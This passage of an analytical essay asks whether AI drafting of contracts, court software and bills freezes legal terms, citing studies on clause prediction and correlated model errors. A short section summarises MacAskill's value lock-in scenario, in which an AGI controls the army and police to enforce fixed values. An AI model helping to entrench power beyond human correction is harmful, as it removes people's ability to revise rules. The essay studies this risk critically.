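| Registration rights (an investor's right to have shares registered for public sale) | 67% |
| Indemnification (a promise to cover another party's losses) | 61% |

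The first three types follow templates closely, while parties tend to negotiate the others. Arbel and Hoffman also had a model judge whether each hidden clause matched or reversed the default, meaning either the market term or the legal default rule. The six models were right 93.6% of the time when the clause matched the default and 59.8% when the clause reversed it.

If the classifying model put every clause in one group or the other, the overall score implies that about 22 of the 119 clauses reversed a default. Those 22 would have produced nearly 60% of the errors.

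All six models missed the same five contracts, and in each the hidden clause reversed a default. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the licensor's consent. All six models chose the same wrong answer on two of these contracts. On each of the other three, they split between two wrong answers, with at least four models choosing the same one.

This is correlated error, in which many models make the same mistake. Across all 119 contracts, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Suppose two models each miss 13% of clauses. If their errors were unrelated, the second would miss 13% of the clauses the first missed. With a correlation of 0.54, it would miss about 60% of them. Some of the overlap must come from clauses that nobody could have inferred from the rest of the contract,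 so it doesn't all reflect a shared preference for standard terms.

### What prediction reveals about drafting

A good predictor should favour the market term. About 82% of clauses in this sample follow the default, so a reader with no other information will be right most often by choosing the default every time. The gap between 93.6% and 59.8% therefore doesn't by itself show that models would spread common terms further.

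A better measure compares how often the models and the parties chose the default. The models chose it for 93.6% of the clauses that matched it. They got 59.8% of the clauses that reversed it right, so they chose the default for at most 40.2% of those. Overall, they chose the default in at most 84% of their answers, compared with 82% of the contracts. In the toy model, this would be an exponent of at most 1.1, much lower than the 1.5 used in the earlier examples.

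The calculation rests on about 22 unusual clauses, and Arbel and Hoffman call the sorting by a model suggestive, since even experts might disagree about what the default is. But the result fits their other evidence that models respond to the deal.

Models probably favour the prevailing term more strongly when drafting than they did in this test. Here they could read everything else the parties had agreed, including terms that hinted at the missing one. Someone who uses a one-sentence prompt to ask a chatbot for a supply agreement provides no such hints, so the model has only its general expectations to rely on. The test also listed the unusual term among four options, whereas a model drafting a new clause has to generate it without being shown it.

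In a further test that came closer to drafting, Arbel and Hoffman asked models to reconstruct a hidden clause in each of 145 newly filed agreements, and another model, GPT-5.6, graded the results. The models scored 53% with only a description of the dispute and 61% when they also had the rest of the contract. The contract helped more on the hardest disputes, where it raised the models' accuracy about which side should win from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance.

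In these reconstruction tests, the right answer is whatever the parties signed. Even a perfect score wouldn't settle how a model drafts, because a drafter may want a term that hardly anyone has signed before.

### Clauses that models write themselves

Narayanan and Singh found a somewhat different problem when they tested clauses generated by four small models, which often wrote the general rule and left out the exceptions. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of them, sometimes limited a provider's liability to the fees paid without making exceptions for fraud, breaches of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. Claude Haiku 4.5 might require "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customer data but omit any duty to report a breach. The most common grade, given to 36% of the clauses, was for wording that was ambiguous or carried some risk but wasn't clearly defective.

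Lawyers for large companies routinely negotiate exceptions like these, so the models' clauses may have been more basic than the market term. A model's default can therefore differ from the market term, and a user who accepts the first draft may get a worse term than is usual in practice. Narayanan and Singh didn't compare the models' clauses with signed contracts, so their results can't show how often this happens.

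*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier research, in which GPT models drafted complaints for cryptocurrency lawsuits. The complaints were nearly as convincing as lawyers' versions but shorter and less detailed.

Older drafting tools standardise text much more strictly than language models do. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, found that 88.3% of the policies made with the generator PrivacyBee contained exactly the same paragraph on users' rights. These policies also disclosed far more than most, so the uniformity helped users. Another generator, Datenschutzpartner, had left several versions of its disclosures in circulation. A language model has no fixed paragraph to insert, so it can only make documents more uniform by repeatedly choosing similar content.

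### How alike different models' answers are

Whether AI makes contracts more uniform across the whole market depends partly on how similar the models are. The best-known study of model similarity is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They gave models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of responses with software that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

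When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

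*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes what these scores mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and a style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

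Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the river appeared in 90% of the original responses they re-examined and in 80.5% of the responses they collected from 15 newer models. The other responses used less common images, including a pickpocket and a glacier.

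However, people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and neither study measured how often they do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Without knowing how often people use the metaphor, nobody can tell whether models overuse it or use it about as often as people do. Likewise, a model's output on contract terms means little until someone compares it with the market. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), they found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after adjusting for the structure of the responses.

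*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models frequently gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more similar errors. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

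*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human figure comes from separate research, which makes the comparison less reliable. Forecasters' errors also correlate somewhat whenever an event surprises everyone.

These results suggest that a second model is a weak check on the first in contract review. If a supplier's model and a customer's model both treat an unusual clause as an error, the two sides will seem to have reached that view independently. A firm that wants an independent opinion would do better to consult someone who knows why the clause is there.

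### Whether instructions and templates remove the pull

Asking a model for an unusual answer works to some extent. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of the metaphor request. In one, they told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five wordings made the responses more varied on most measures. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers' labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and about twice as many answers couldn't be classified.

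A request to avoid the usual answer also leaves the choice of replacement to the model, which is fine for a poem, but a contract needs a particular term. Such a request can even backfire. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied requests such as naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris". Models often used the forbidden word anyway, and in 27% of those failures the instruction had made the word more likely. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found that models often failed to follow instructions that went against their training habits, such as a ban on bullet points.

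Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but stating the desired term still seems safer. The manufacturer's manager should ask for a clause covering all drawings, stamped or unstamped, instead of telling the model not to use the stamped-papers rule.

Supplying a template should also help, because the model can copy the unusual clause instead of inventing it. Research has concentrated on the earlier step of finding the right template. *ACORD* (2025), for instance, tests how well software retrieves precedents for a drafter, using a set of expert-rated queries and clauses. A tool could score very well on this test and still change the retrieved clause back towards the market term while fitting it into the draft.

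None of these studies tested whether a model keeps an unusual contract term when the user asks for it. The experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could pick a clause that they know appears in 30% of recent contracts of some type and have a model draft 200 contracts in response to each of four requests:

- a bare request for that type of contract;
- the same request with the unusual term spelled out;
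- the same request with a statement of which side the user is on;
- the same request with a template that contains the unusual term.

The bare request would measure sharpening. With 200 drafts, the margin of error is about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 30% expected without sharpening from the 22% that the toy model predicts at an exponent of 1.5. The other three requests would show how easily users can overcome sharpening. The researchers would have to read each draft in full, because a draft could include the requested clause but undermine it elsewhere, for example with a definition of "confidential information" that still requires a stamp.

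### Contracts signed since 2023

Laboratory tests can't show what has happened to real contracts, and the evidence on those is thin. The technology agreements in Bloomberg Government's report rarely address AI's risks, which looks like evidence of a freeze.

Lawyers who negotiate these deals, by contrast, describe terms that are changing. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) says that two years earlier many technology agreements dealt with AI through a generic disclaimer, if they mentioned it at all, and calls that approach inadequate today. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, *Contracting around AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that AI provisions were "proliferating" in licences, service agreements and corporate deals. It added that lawyers had few templates and were negotiating a wide range of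 risks from scratch.

Both accounts could be accurate. The Bloomberg search covered only publicly filed agreements, some from 2023, before many lawyers had thought about the subject. Law firms see newer deals, but they have a reason to tell clients that old contracts need revising. Many of the new terms may also be in suppliers' standard contracts, which companies rarely file. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout, finds that AI vendors are setting terms on liability and data ownership, often to their own advantage.

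Tariffs may be an example of contract terms changing quickly. After the United States raised them in 2025, companies had an obvious reason to specify who would pay if the rates changed again. PYMNTS's *Tariffs Are Reshaping How Companies Buy and Sell Each Other* (2026) reports that uncertainty over tariffs has changed how both sides of a possible merger think, starting with their first meeting. A count of tariff clauses in signed agreements would be better evidence that the contracts themselves have changed.

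Identifying AI's effect in either example requires a comparison group, to estimate how the same contracts would have changed without AI. The missing AI terms may reflect ordinary delay, since lawyers were slow to respond to new risks long before they had AI, as with the pari passu clause. A rapid spread of tariff clauses wouldn't prove that AI helps, because pandemic wording reached almost every merger agreement after the Tiffany dispute, when few lawyers were drafting with language models.

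### A study that could isolate AI's effect

A suitable study would compare the contracts of firms that adopted AI drafting with those of similar firms that adopted it later. It would measure how much the variety of clauses in each group's contracts changed after the first group started using AI.

One simple measure of variety is the chance that two contracts picked at random contain different versions of a clause. If the versions have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, that chance is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). It is 0 when every contract has the same version. In the invented example below, a clause has three versions, and both groups of firms start with the same mix.

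| | Mix of versions before | Mix of versions after | Variety before | Variety after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | 50%, 30%, 20% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Similar firms that adopted later | 50%, 30%, 20% | 55%, 28%, 17% | 0.62 | 0.59 | −0.03 |

The second group became slightly more uniform without AI, perhaps because of a court ruling that affected everyone. Subtracting that group's change leaves a drop of 0.13 that AI might explain.

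Adelson and Nyarko's collection would supply much of the "before" data, because it ends in 2023, when few firms had adopted AI drafting tools. It identifies each contract's type and links it to the companies involved, so researchers could compare the same company's contracts over time. It also marks amendments, which researchers could leave out because they tend to preserve the original contract's wording. Later filings are public, so the main obstacle to extending the collection would be the work involved.

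A study of academic writing shows how such measurements can go wrong. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, counting the four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. An average of 0.39% of phrases were shared from 2009 to 2020, and between 0.42% and 0.45% in every year from 2021 to 2025. This rise could be mistaken for the influence of chatbots, but it began three conferences before the first papers whose writers could have used them, and the figure returned to 0.39% in 2026. A contract study would need several years of data from before adoption to check whether the two groups of firms were already diverging.

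The same study had two problems that a study of contracts would also face. An early version compared 31 papers from some years with only nine from others, and the smaller samples produced a false decline in shared phrases. After the researchers corrected this, the most widely shared phrases in the 2020 papers came from a copyright notice that the publisher had added. Contract researchers would need to use equal samples and remove the standard headings from SEC filings.

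Finding out who uses AI, and when they started, would be harder. Many law firms announce their tools, but an announcement doesn't show that anyone drafts with them. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looks for signs of AI in court complaints written by people without lawyers. It combines even sentence lengths, words that AI favours and a varied vocabulary, and sets its threshold using complaints from before AI. That method suits amateur writing better than contracts, which already have a peculiar style. It could also make the study circular, because researchers who identified AI-drafted contracts by their similar prose would be bound to find them similar. Using firms' records of which lawyers had access to a tool, and from what date, would avoid this.

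A study comparing the contracts of firms that use AI with those of firms that don't would underestimate AI's effect. Firms that don't use AI also sign contracts that other firms drafted with it, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking at first drafts, but firms would have to share them.

Researchers would also need to measure variety both within firms and between them. If a firm loaded its own playbook into an AI tool, its contracts might become nearly identical to each other but less like other firms' contracts. Variety would then fall within the firm but could stay the same or rise across the market.

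A fall in variety could mean that firms are converging on a better clause, so researchers testing for freezing should also follow a clause with a known fault and an accepted correction, such as the No Recourse clause in private equity contracts. Firms that draft with AI should adopt the correction later than similar firms that don't if AI freezes terms, and sooner if it makes bad terms easier to change.

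## Courts, legislation and treaties

Two companies can keep a bad contract clause indefinitely, and neither can normally change it alone. But a higher court can overrule a precedent, and a legislature can amend a statute, without the consent of everyone bound by it. Congress even supplied a new interest rate for private contracts when LIBOR ended. Treaties are closer to contracts, because each country generally has to agree to a change. AI drafting can't remove these powers of revision, but it could make judges, legislators and governments less likely to use them.

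### Rules built into court software

Courts are already adopting AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares how courts in Brazil, China and the United States use it for core judicial work, court management and dealing with the public.

In common-law countries, judges develop much of the law one case at a time. They apply an old rule to a new problem by analogy and gradually revise the rule if it fits poorly. Older judges also retire, and younger ones bring different experience. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning rules and procedures into algorithms would give them "a new kind of permanency" and so slow the law's development. She calls the result technological-legal lock-in.

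The first difficulty is that programmers have to settle questions the written rule leaves open. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote programs to enforce a speed limit. They had to decide, for example, whether to ticket minor infractions and whether a cluster of violations counted as one. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5.

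Once an agency adopts one version, changing it takes money and staff, and anyone who benefits from it may lobby to keep it. Few outsiders may know there was a choice. Software trained on past decisions will also keep reflecting the values of that period until someone retrains it.

Judges could overrule the software, but Crootof doubts that they would do it often enough. Designers expect judges to step in only for unusual cases. But when social attitudes change, an outdated rule produces unfair results in ordinary cases, so judges would have to step in constantly. After years of relying on the software, they may also have lost the skill or confidence to disagree with it. She proposes compulsory retraining, a planned end date for each system and a budget for both. She accepts that permanence is sometimes useful, since countries deliberately make their constitutions hard to amend.

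Language models weaken part of this argument, because officials can give a model the new text of a rule without reprogramming the system. Abu Dhabi and OpenAI launched an initiative in late 2026 that lets AI check routine cases against government rules and links each decision to the exact clauses, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). These links make a rule much easier to find and question than one hidden in code. Officials who amend a clause would still have to test whether the decisions change with it.

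Even accurate software could slow legal change by making exceptions rarer. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) distinguishes "equitable justice", in which judges use moral discretion, from "codified justice", which favours standardisation. Codified justice is older than AI, and a Jotwell review of the article mentions the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables for awarding disability benefits. But AI makes it cheaper and gives it an appearance of impartiality. Re and Solow-Niederman expect this to change what people want from courts. As people get used to standardised decisions, a judge's discretion may start to look like a defect, which would increase the demand for AI.

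New rules often begin as exceptions. For example, a judge might excuse a tenant who missed a deadline because the landlord's payment website was down. Later judges can follow that decision, which would not exist if software enforced the deadline every time.

This prediction is plausible but untested, and little would change in areas where officials already follow a table. One response is to leave discretionary decisions to people. The Jotwell review gives the example of football, where video evidence generally settles whether a goal was scored but the referee still decides on penalties and sendings-off. Re and Solow-Niederman think a larger government role in the market for AI justice is the most promising single response. That would at least clarify who is responsible for keeping the software up to date.

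### Filling the gaps in contracts

Courts could also reinforce the prevailing contract terms directly. When a contract doesn't address an issue, courts now apply a legal default rule. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts also consider a language model's prediction of what the parties would have written.

Under Arbel and Hoffman's proposal, one side's lawyer gives the contract to a model and asks what a term covering the missing point would say. In the dispute over the extra bottles, the lawyer might report that the model assigns an 87% probability to a binding forecast, which would make the drinks company pay, and 11% to a non-binding one. The lawyer has to disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and any web access. The other side can run its own test with a different prompt or model. The judge weighs the results as contested evidence and can appoint a neutral expert. They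 don't recommend letting models write the decision. Their illustration is optimistic, because the models in their experiment did no better than the public on the bottles contract.

The risk is greatest for unusual deals, where the models were much less accurate. Suppose a buyer and a supplier both understood that the buyer would pay for unsold stock, which is unusual in their industry, but neither wrote it down. A model would probably predict the usual term. If the court relied on that prediction, the supplier would lose, and other lawyers would take the ruling as a sign that the buyer doesn't have to pay for unsold stock when such a contract doesn't mention it.

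A judge relying on trade custom could make the same mistake. But relying on a model's prediction would change who controls the default. Judges and legislators can update a legal default rule, but a predicted market term changes only after enough companies have signed different contracts and a model has learned from them.

Courts and legislatures also make some default rules unattractive on purpose. A "penalty default" favours the other side when a party could easily have written a clear term but didn't, which gives that party a reason to write one. It would lose that reason if courts filled the gap with the usual term. Arbel and Hoffman list penalty defaults among the doctrines that courts might still use when a party stayed silent strategically.

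They also concede that predictions may favour companies in consumer contracts. The main alternative, asking consumers what they would reasonably expect, has a similar bias, because people tend to expect the terms they are used to. A harsh term can therefore become the legal standard under either method simply by being common.

### Frozen and updating models

Companies could agree in advance on how a court should fill gaps in their contracts. Arbel and Hoffman suggest a "Choice of Model" clause, which names an AI model and a procedure for using it. Contracts already adopt outside documents, such as ISDA's definitions or a particular dictionary, in a similar way.

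The clause has to deal with new versions of the model. Arbel and Hoffman would read a clause that names no version as covering later ones, because a court has read a reference to industry rules that way when the parties knew to expect revisions. Parties who wanted only the version in force at signing would have to say so. Arbel and Hoffman note that Ken Adams takes the opposite view in his drafting manual, that such a reference means the version at signing. A careful drafter would therefore state whether later versions apply.

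In a Florida divorce case, the Famiglios disputed a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of their marriage up to the date when either of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. For a 2024 article, Arbel and Hoffman put the question to an OpenAI model, which favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI later withdrew that model. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) tested its successor in *Generative Misinterpretation*, and the new model favoured the first filing by more than 2 to 1.

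Under an updating clause, a software release could have moved those millions from one spouse to the other. A frozen clause would have prevented that, but the spouses could have consulted the model only if someone had kept a working copy.

Freezing the model also fixes the market norms it relies on. In the eighteenth year of a 20-year supply contract, it would fill a gap with whatever term was normal before the contract began. The parties may prefer that, since they set their price with those norms in mind. An updating model could use a term that has since become standard, which might be better or worse.

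Parties would be safer running the contract through the model before signing and spelling out any term it gets wrong. Arbel and Hoffman expect sophisticated parties to do this, which would make unusual terms easier to protect. But a party that dislikes a prediction may stay quiet to avoid an argument, and a court might then treat the silence as consent. If thousands of contracts named the same model, its predictions would become a body of default terms that nobody had drafted or approved. Naming several models would help less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

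Grimmelmann and colleagues object to the whole approach. They were responding to the 2024 article, not the later experiment with hidden clauses, and they tested models that are now old. Small changes in wording reversed the result in the Famiglio case. GPT-3.5 gave "first" twice the probability of "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but gave "second" five times the probability of "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When they made the question multiple choice, the model gave option A a probability of 91% whichever date it stood for. Companies can't predict a ruling based on such a model unless they can also predict the court's prompt.

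They also argue that consistent answers aren't necessarily legitimate. If courts always ruled for the party with the longer name, their decisions would be cheap and predictable but plainly wrong.

The hidden-clause experiment answers some of this criticism, because it compares predictions with terms that the parties signed. Arbel and Hoffman also reanalysed data from another critic, Jonathan Choi, who had reworded five legal disputes 2,000 times each. GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings in two of the disputes, but in 28% to 52% for the two least stable. The hidden-clause experiment also covered only points on which the parties had agreed. Real gaps include points on which they would have disagreed, where there may be no hidden agreement to recover.

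Better models should be more reliable, but they could make freezing worse. A consistent model would favour the usual term in every court that used it, whereas an erratic one sometimes favours an unusual term.

### Keeping decisions open to challenge

Some legal scholars, including Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie in their 2023 book *The Legal Singularity*, hope that prediction will eventually resolve almost any legal question instantly. Markou replies in *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026), a Cambridge working paper, that the delays, written reasons and appeals these scholars want to reduce are what allow people to contest and revise the law.

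Markou draws on Reuben Binns's observation that one ruling can overturn a line of earlier cases, while one new training example only adds to what a model has learned. Suppose the highest court rejects a rule that courts have applied in 10,000 cases, and courts decide 500 cases under the new rule over the next year. Lawyers would immediately stop relying on the 10,000 older cases, but those cases would still make up 95% of a model's training examples. A tool that searches current law could avoid the problem if its operators marked the old cases as overruled.

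Automation can also build important decisions into software, where an appeal can't easily change them. Suppose a benefits agency's software treats gaps in a person's pay records as a sign of undeclared income. Someone with irregular work can appeal and win, but the software will keep making that assumption about everyone else. To change it, the agency may need a new contract with the supplier, new tests and staff training. Markou warns that legal reform then means replacing a system, which costs far more than winning an argument.

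Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Markou cites, shows that this can happen with very simple software. The scheme averaged people's annual income over the year to decide whether they had received too much in benefits. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using the method until late 2019. Officials made that choice, so better technology wouldn't have prevented it. Still, the case shows that an automated rule may stay in place after people win individual challenges to it.

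Markou proposes that agencies keep a pause between detecting a suspected breach and punishing it, and that the public be able to challenge a system's categories and thresholds. He also proposes a right to review by a different system, run by a different institution. If an appeal only runs the same model again, he writes, "it is a loop". He also argues that a legal order built on continuous prediction would no longer be law. That claim depends on a contested theory of what law is, but the proposals make sense without it.

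### Copied treaties and bills

Governments copied rules on a large scale long before they had language models. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*, Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig (2019) compared the texts of several hundred trade agreements. Most took a sizeable majority of their content word for word from an earlier agreement, and at least 100 took 80% or more from a single treaty. Copying was most common among governments with few drafting resources and among powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules.

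Small differences in the rate of copying have large effects over time. Suppose each treaty copies 80% of the one before and the changes fall at random. After ten rounds, about 11% of the original text would remain. If each treaty copied 95%, about 60% would remain. A drafting tool that made negotiators slightly more inclined to keep the old wording could therefore make it last much longer.

American state legislators often copy bills from interest groups. For the 2019 investigation *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills with model legislation, the ready-made bills that companies and advocacy groups circulate. They found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law.

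These figures show that AI drafting would continue an established practice of copying, as with contracts. They don't show that the copied rules were bad. An exporter benefits when 20 countries word their customs rules the same way, and American states adopt uniform commercial laws on purpose.

AI could either increase or reduce legislators' reliance on borrowed bills. A legislator with one staff member could use a model to adapt a borrowed bill to local conditions, or to write an alternative to the lobbyists' version. A lobbyist could ask for 50 rewordings of the same bill, which would be much harder for journalists to trace by matching text. A legislator who asked only for "a bill on data privacy" would probably get the approach that other states had already taken.

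Governments have begun to bring AI into the drafting of laws and regulations. The United Arab Emirates approved an office for AI-assisted lawmaking in April 2025. In November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of its cabinet, said the government was developing a "legislative intelligence" system, according to *مريم الحمادي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). In the United States, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. These reports show that officials want to draft with AI, but they don't yet show whether the resulting rules resemble older ones more closely.

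### Five ways to correct a rule

AI drafting does not remove the formal power to correct a rule, but it could affect whether people notice a fault and how they respond. The effects in the table are inferences, since nobody appears to have measured them.

| Route | Who can use it | What AI drafting leaves intact | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A party to a case | A higher court can reject the rule for everyone | Both courts may consult the same model, or an agency may not update its software after the ruling |
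| Amendment | A legislature or agency | Lawmakers can replace the text without everyone's consent | A model may base the replacement on the old rule |
| Election | Voters | Voters can remove the lawmakers responsible | Voters may not know that a software setting or a model's default shaped the rule |
| Renegotiation | All the parties to a treaty or contract | Each party can propose new terms or refuse them | Advisers on every side may treat the common text as the only reasonable one |
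| Expiry | Nobody has to start it | The rule ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it | Cheap drafting makes it easy to renew the old text without rethinking it |

Amendment is the strongest protection against frozen rules, because a legislature can change a rule without winning over everyone who benefits from it. Amendment also gains the most from AI, which can search a whole statute book for provisions that conflict or no longer serve a purpose. But legislators still need a reason to act, and they may never take up an outdated rule that harms a small group.

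Elections are a slower and less precise check. Voters choose between candidates with positions on hundreds of subjects, and few will change their vote over one badly drafted regulation. Elections are an even weaker check in the United Arab Emirates, where the partly elected federal assembly has only an advisory role. Finding faults in an AI-drafted law there depends more on officials.

Treaties are the most likely of the public rules to freeze, because changing them requires each party's consent, as changing bonds required each bondholder's under the unanimity rule. Italy, for example, has held up the euro area's stronger voting clause since 2023. AI could help a small government compare hundreds of treaties and find a better precedent than the one a powerful partner offers, but the partner would still have to accept it.

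An expiry date forces a decision even if nobody has noticed a fault. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, ends after 16 years unless all three countries extend it. But expiry dates would protect against freezing only if renewal involved a real review. Governments could require officials to explain what has changed since the last renewal before a model drafts the next version.

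Appeals need the most protection from AI, because the same model could easily influence both the original decision and the challenge to it. Two courts that consulted the model separately might appear to agree when they had only repeated the same prediction. An appeal court could reduce this risk by reaching a provisional view before looking at the model's answer.

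## Whether frozen terms could amount to value lock-in

Treaties change slowly, but countries sometimes renegotiate or leave them. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about a more lasting freeze called value lock-in, in which a set of values or rules becomes dominant and very hard to change for a very long time, perhaps forever.

The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea of value lock-in to a wide audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares society to molten glass, which is easy to shape while hot but much harder to change once it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes three of his claims as contentious: that society is still fairly malleable, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to start out malleable and become rigid later.

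### Years, decades and near-permanence

A contract term can stay in use for years after it stops being useful, even if no one wants to keep it. The pari passu clause lasted 14 years after the Brussels ruling, then began to change soon after leading lawyers and officials agreed on a replacement.

An institution can resist reform for decades if those who benefit from it can block changes. The United Nations Charter gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions, and all five must ratify any amendment. Their share of the world's population has fallen from over 50% in 1945 to 26%, according to Sharei's *Reviving Article 109*. More than half the UN's members now back a proposal for the five not to use their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, but it needs all five to consent, and only France has committed to it.

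Even the Security Council has changed once, though. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge it from 11 members to 15. China was the only permanent member to vote in favour, yet all five ratified the amendment within 20 months. Sharei credits political pressure from a UN membership that had more than doubled. The amendment left the veto intact, so it is weaker evidence that the five would ever give that up.

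Near-permanent lock-in would last much longer than either of these. MacAskill sets three conditions for it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025): history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and it predictably changes how good that future is. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value.

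MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. They define global value lock-in as a situation where powerful actors might have ended up with many different values, but all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel had earlier used a narrower definition, in which a single AGI decision-maker with unchanging values sits at the top of the world order.

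### Whether copying is enough

Neither definition requires anyone to have planned the result, so unthinking copying could in principle count as value lock-in. Copying easily meets the first of MacAskill's conditions, since clauses often become standard by accident. But copying alone seems unlikely to meet the second.

MacAskill argues that values have kept changing because people die, their successors think differently, and new technology or foreign rivals upset their plans. AGI could remove these causes of change. In his main example, a dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the army and police. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroys one, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution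 means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify the other's systems.

Nobody protects a copied clause from change in this way. Lawyers had left pandemics out of merger agreements for years, but after the Tiffany dispute almost all of them added the word "pandemic", and nobody tried to stop them.

Another of MacAskill's mechanisms for value lock-in is closer to AI drafting. He expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences people design. If people give them today's moral norms, those norms could become entrenched without a dictator. A drafting tool trained on existing contracts passes on today's terms in a similar way, but its users can change what it drafts and its provider can replace it.

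The economist Robin Hanson doubts that even immortal AI would produce stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that companies and cities can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but it "consistently rots". The objection is even stronger for contracts, because copying a clause perfectly doesn't preserve its effect. The wording of Argentina's pari passu clause stayed the same, but the courts gave it a meaning that few people in the market had expected.

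A clause that is slow to be corrected is still far from permanent. Suppose a bad clause has a 10% chance of being corrected each year. It has a 12% chance of surviving for 20 years and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving for a century. If AI drafting cut the yearly chance to 1%, the clause would have a 37% chance of surviving for a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

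To have a real chance of lasting forever, a rule needs a risk of change that keeps falling. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, gives the exact condition. If h(t) is the rate at which change threatens the rule at time t, the chance that it survives until time T is

exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

This stays above zero as T grows only if the risk added up over all future time is finite, so h(t) has to fall faster than 1/t in the long run.

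MacAskill describes how a government might achieve this. It secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 20% chance of falling in each of these lengthening periods, it will almost certainly fall eventually, though it has an 11% chance of surviving ten periods, or over 10,000 years. But if the risk halves with each period, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the government has a 65% chance of never falling.

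AI drafting could make correction less likely for a while, as alternatives become rarer in the training data. Qiu and colleagues proved that a false belief can even become permanent when feedback between people and AI amplifies itself. But a court can still reject a contract clause, and a legislature can replace it, no matter how common the clause has become.

### When a small default matters

Some terms also affect how easily people can change other terms. An ownership term determines who controls an asset and can set the conditions for using it. A liability term determines who pays for a fault, and therefore who has a reason to fix it. Voting and amendment terms determine who must agree to a correction.

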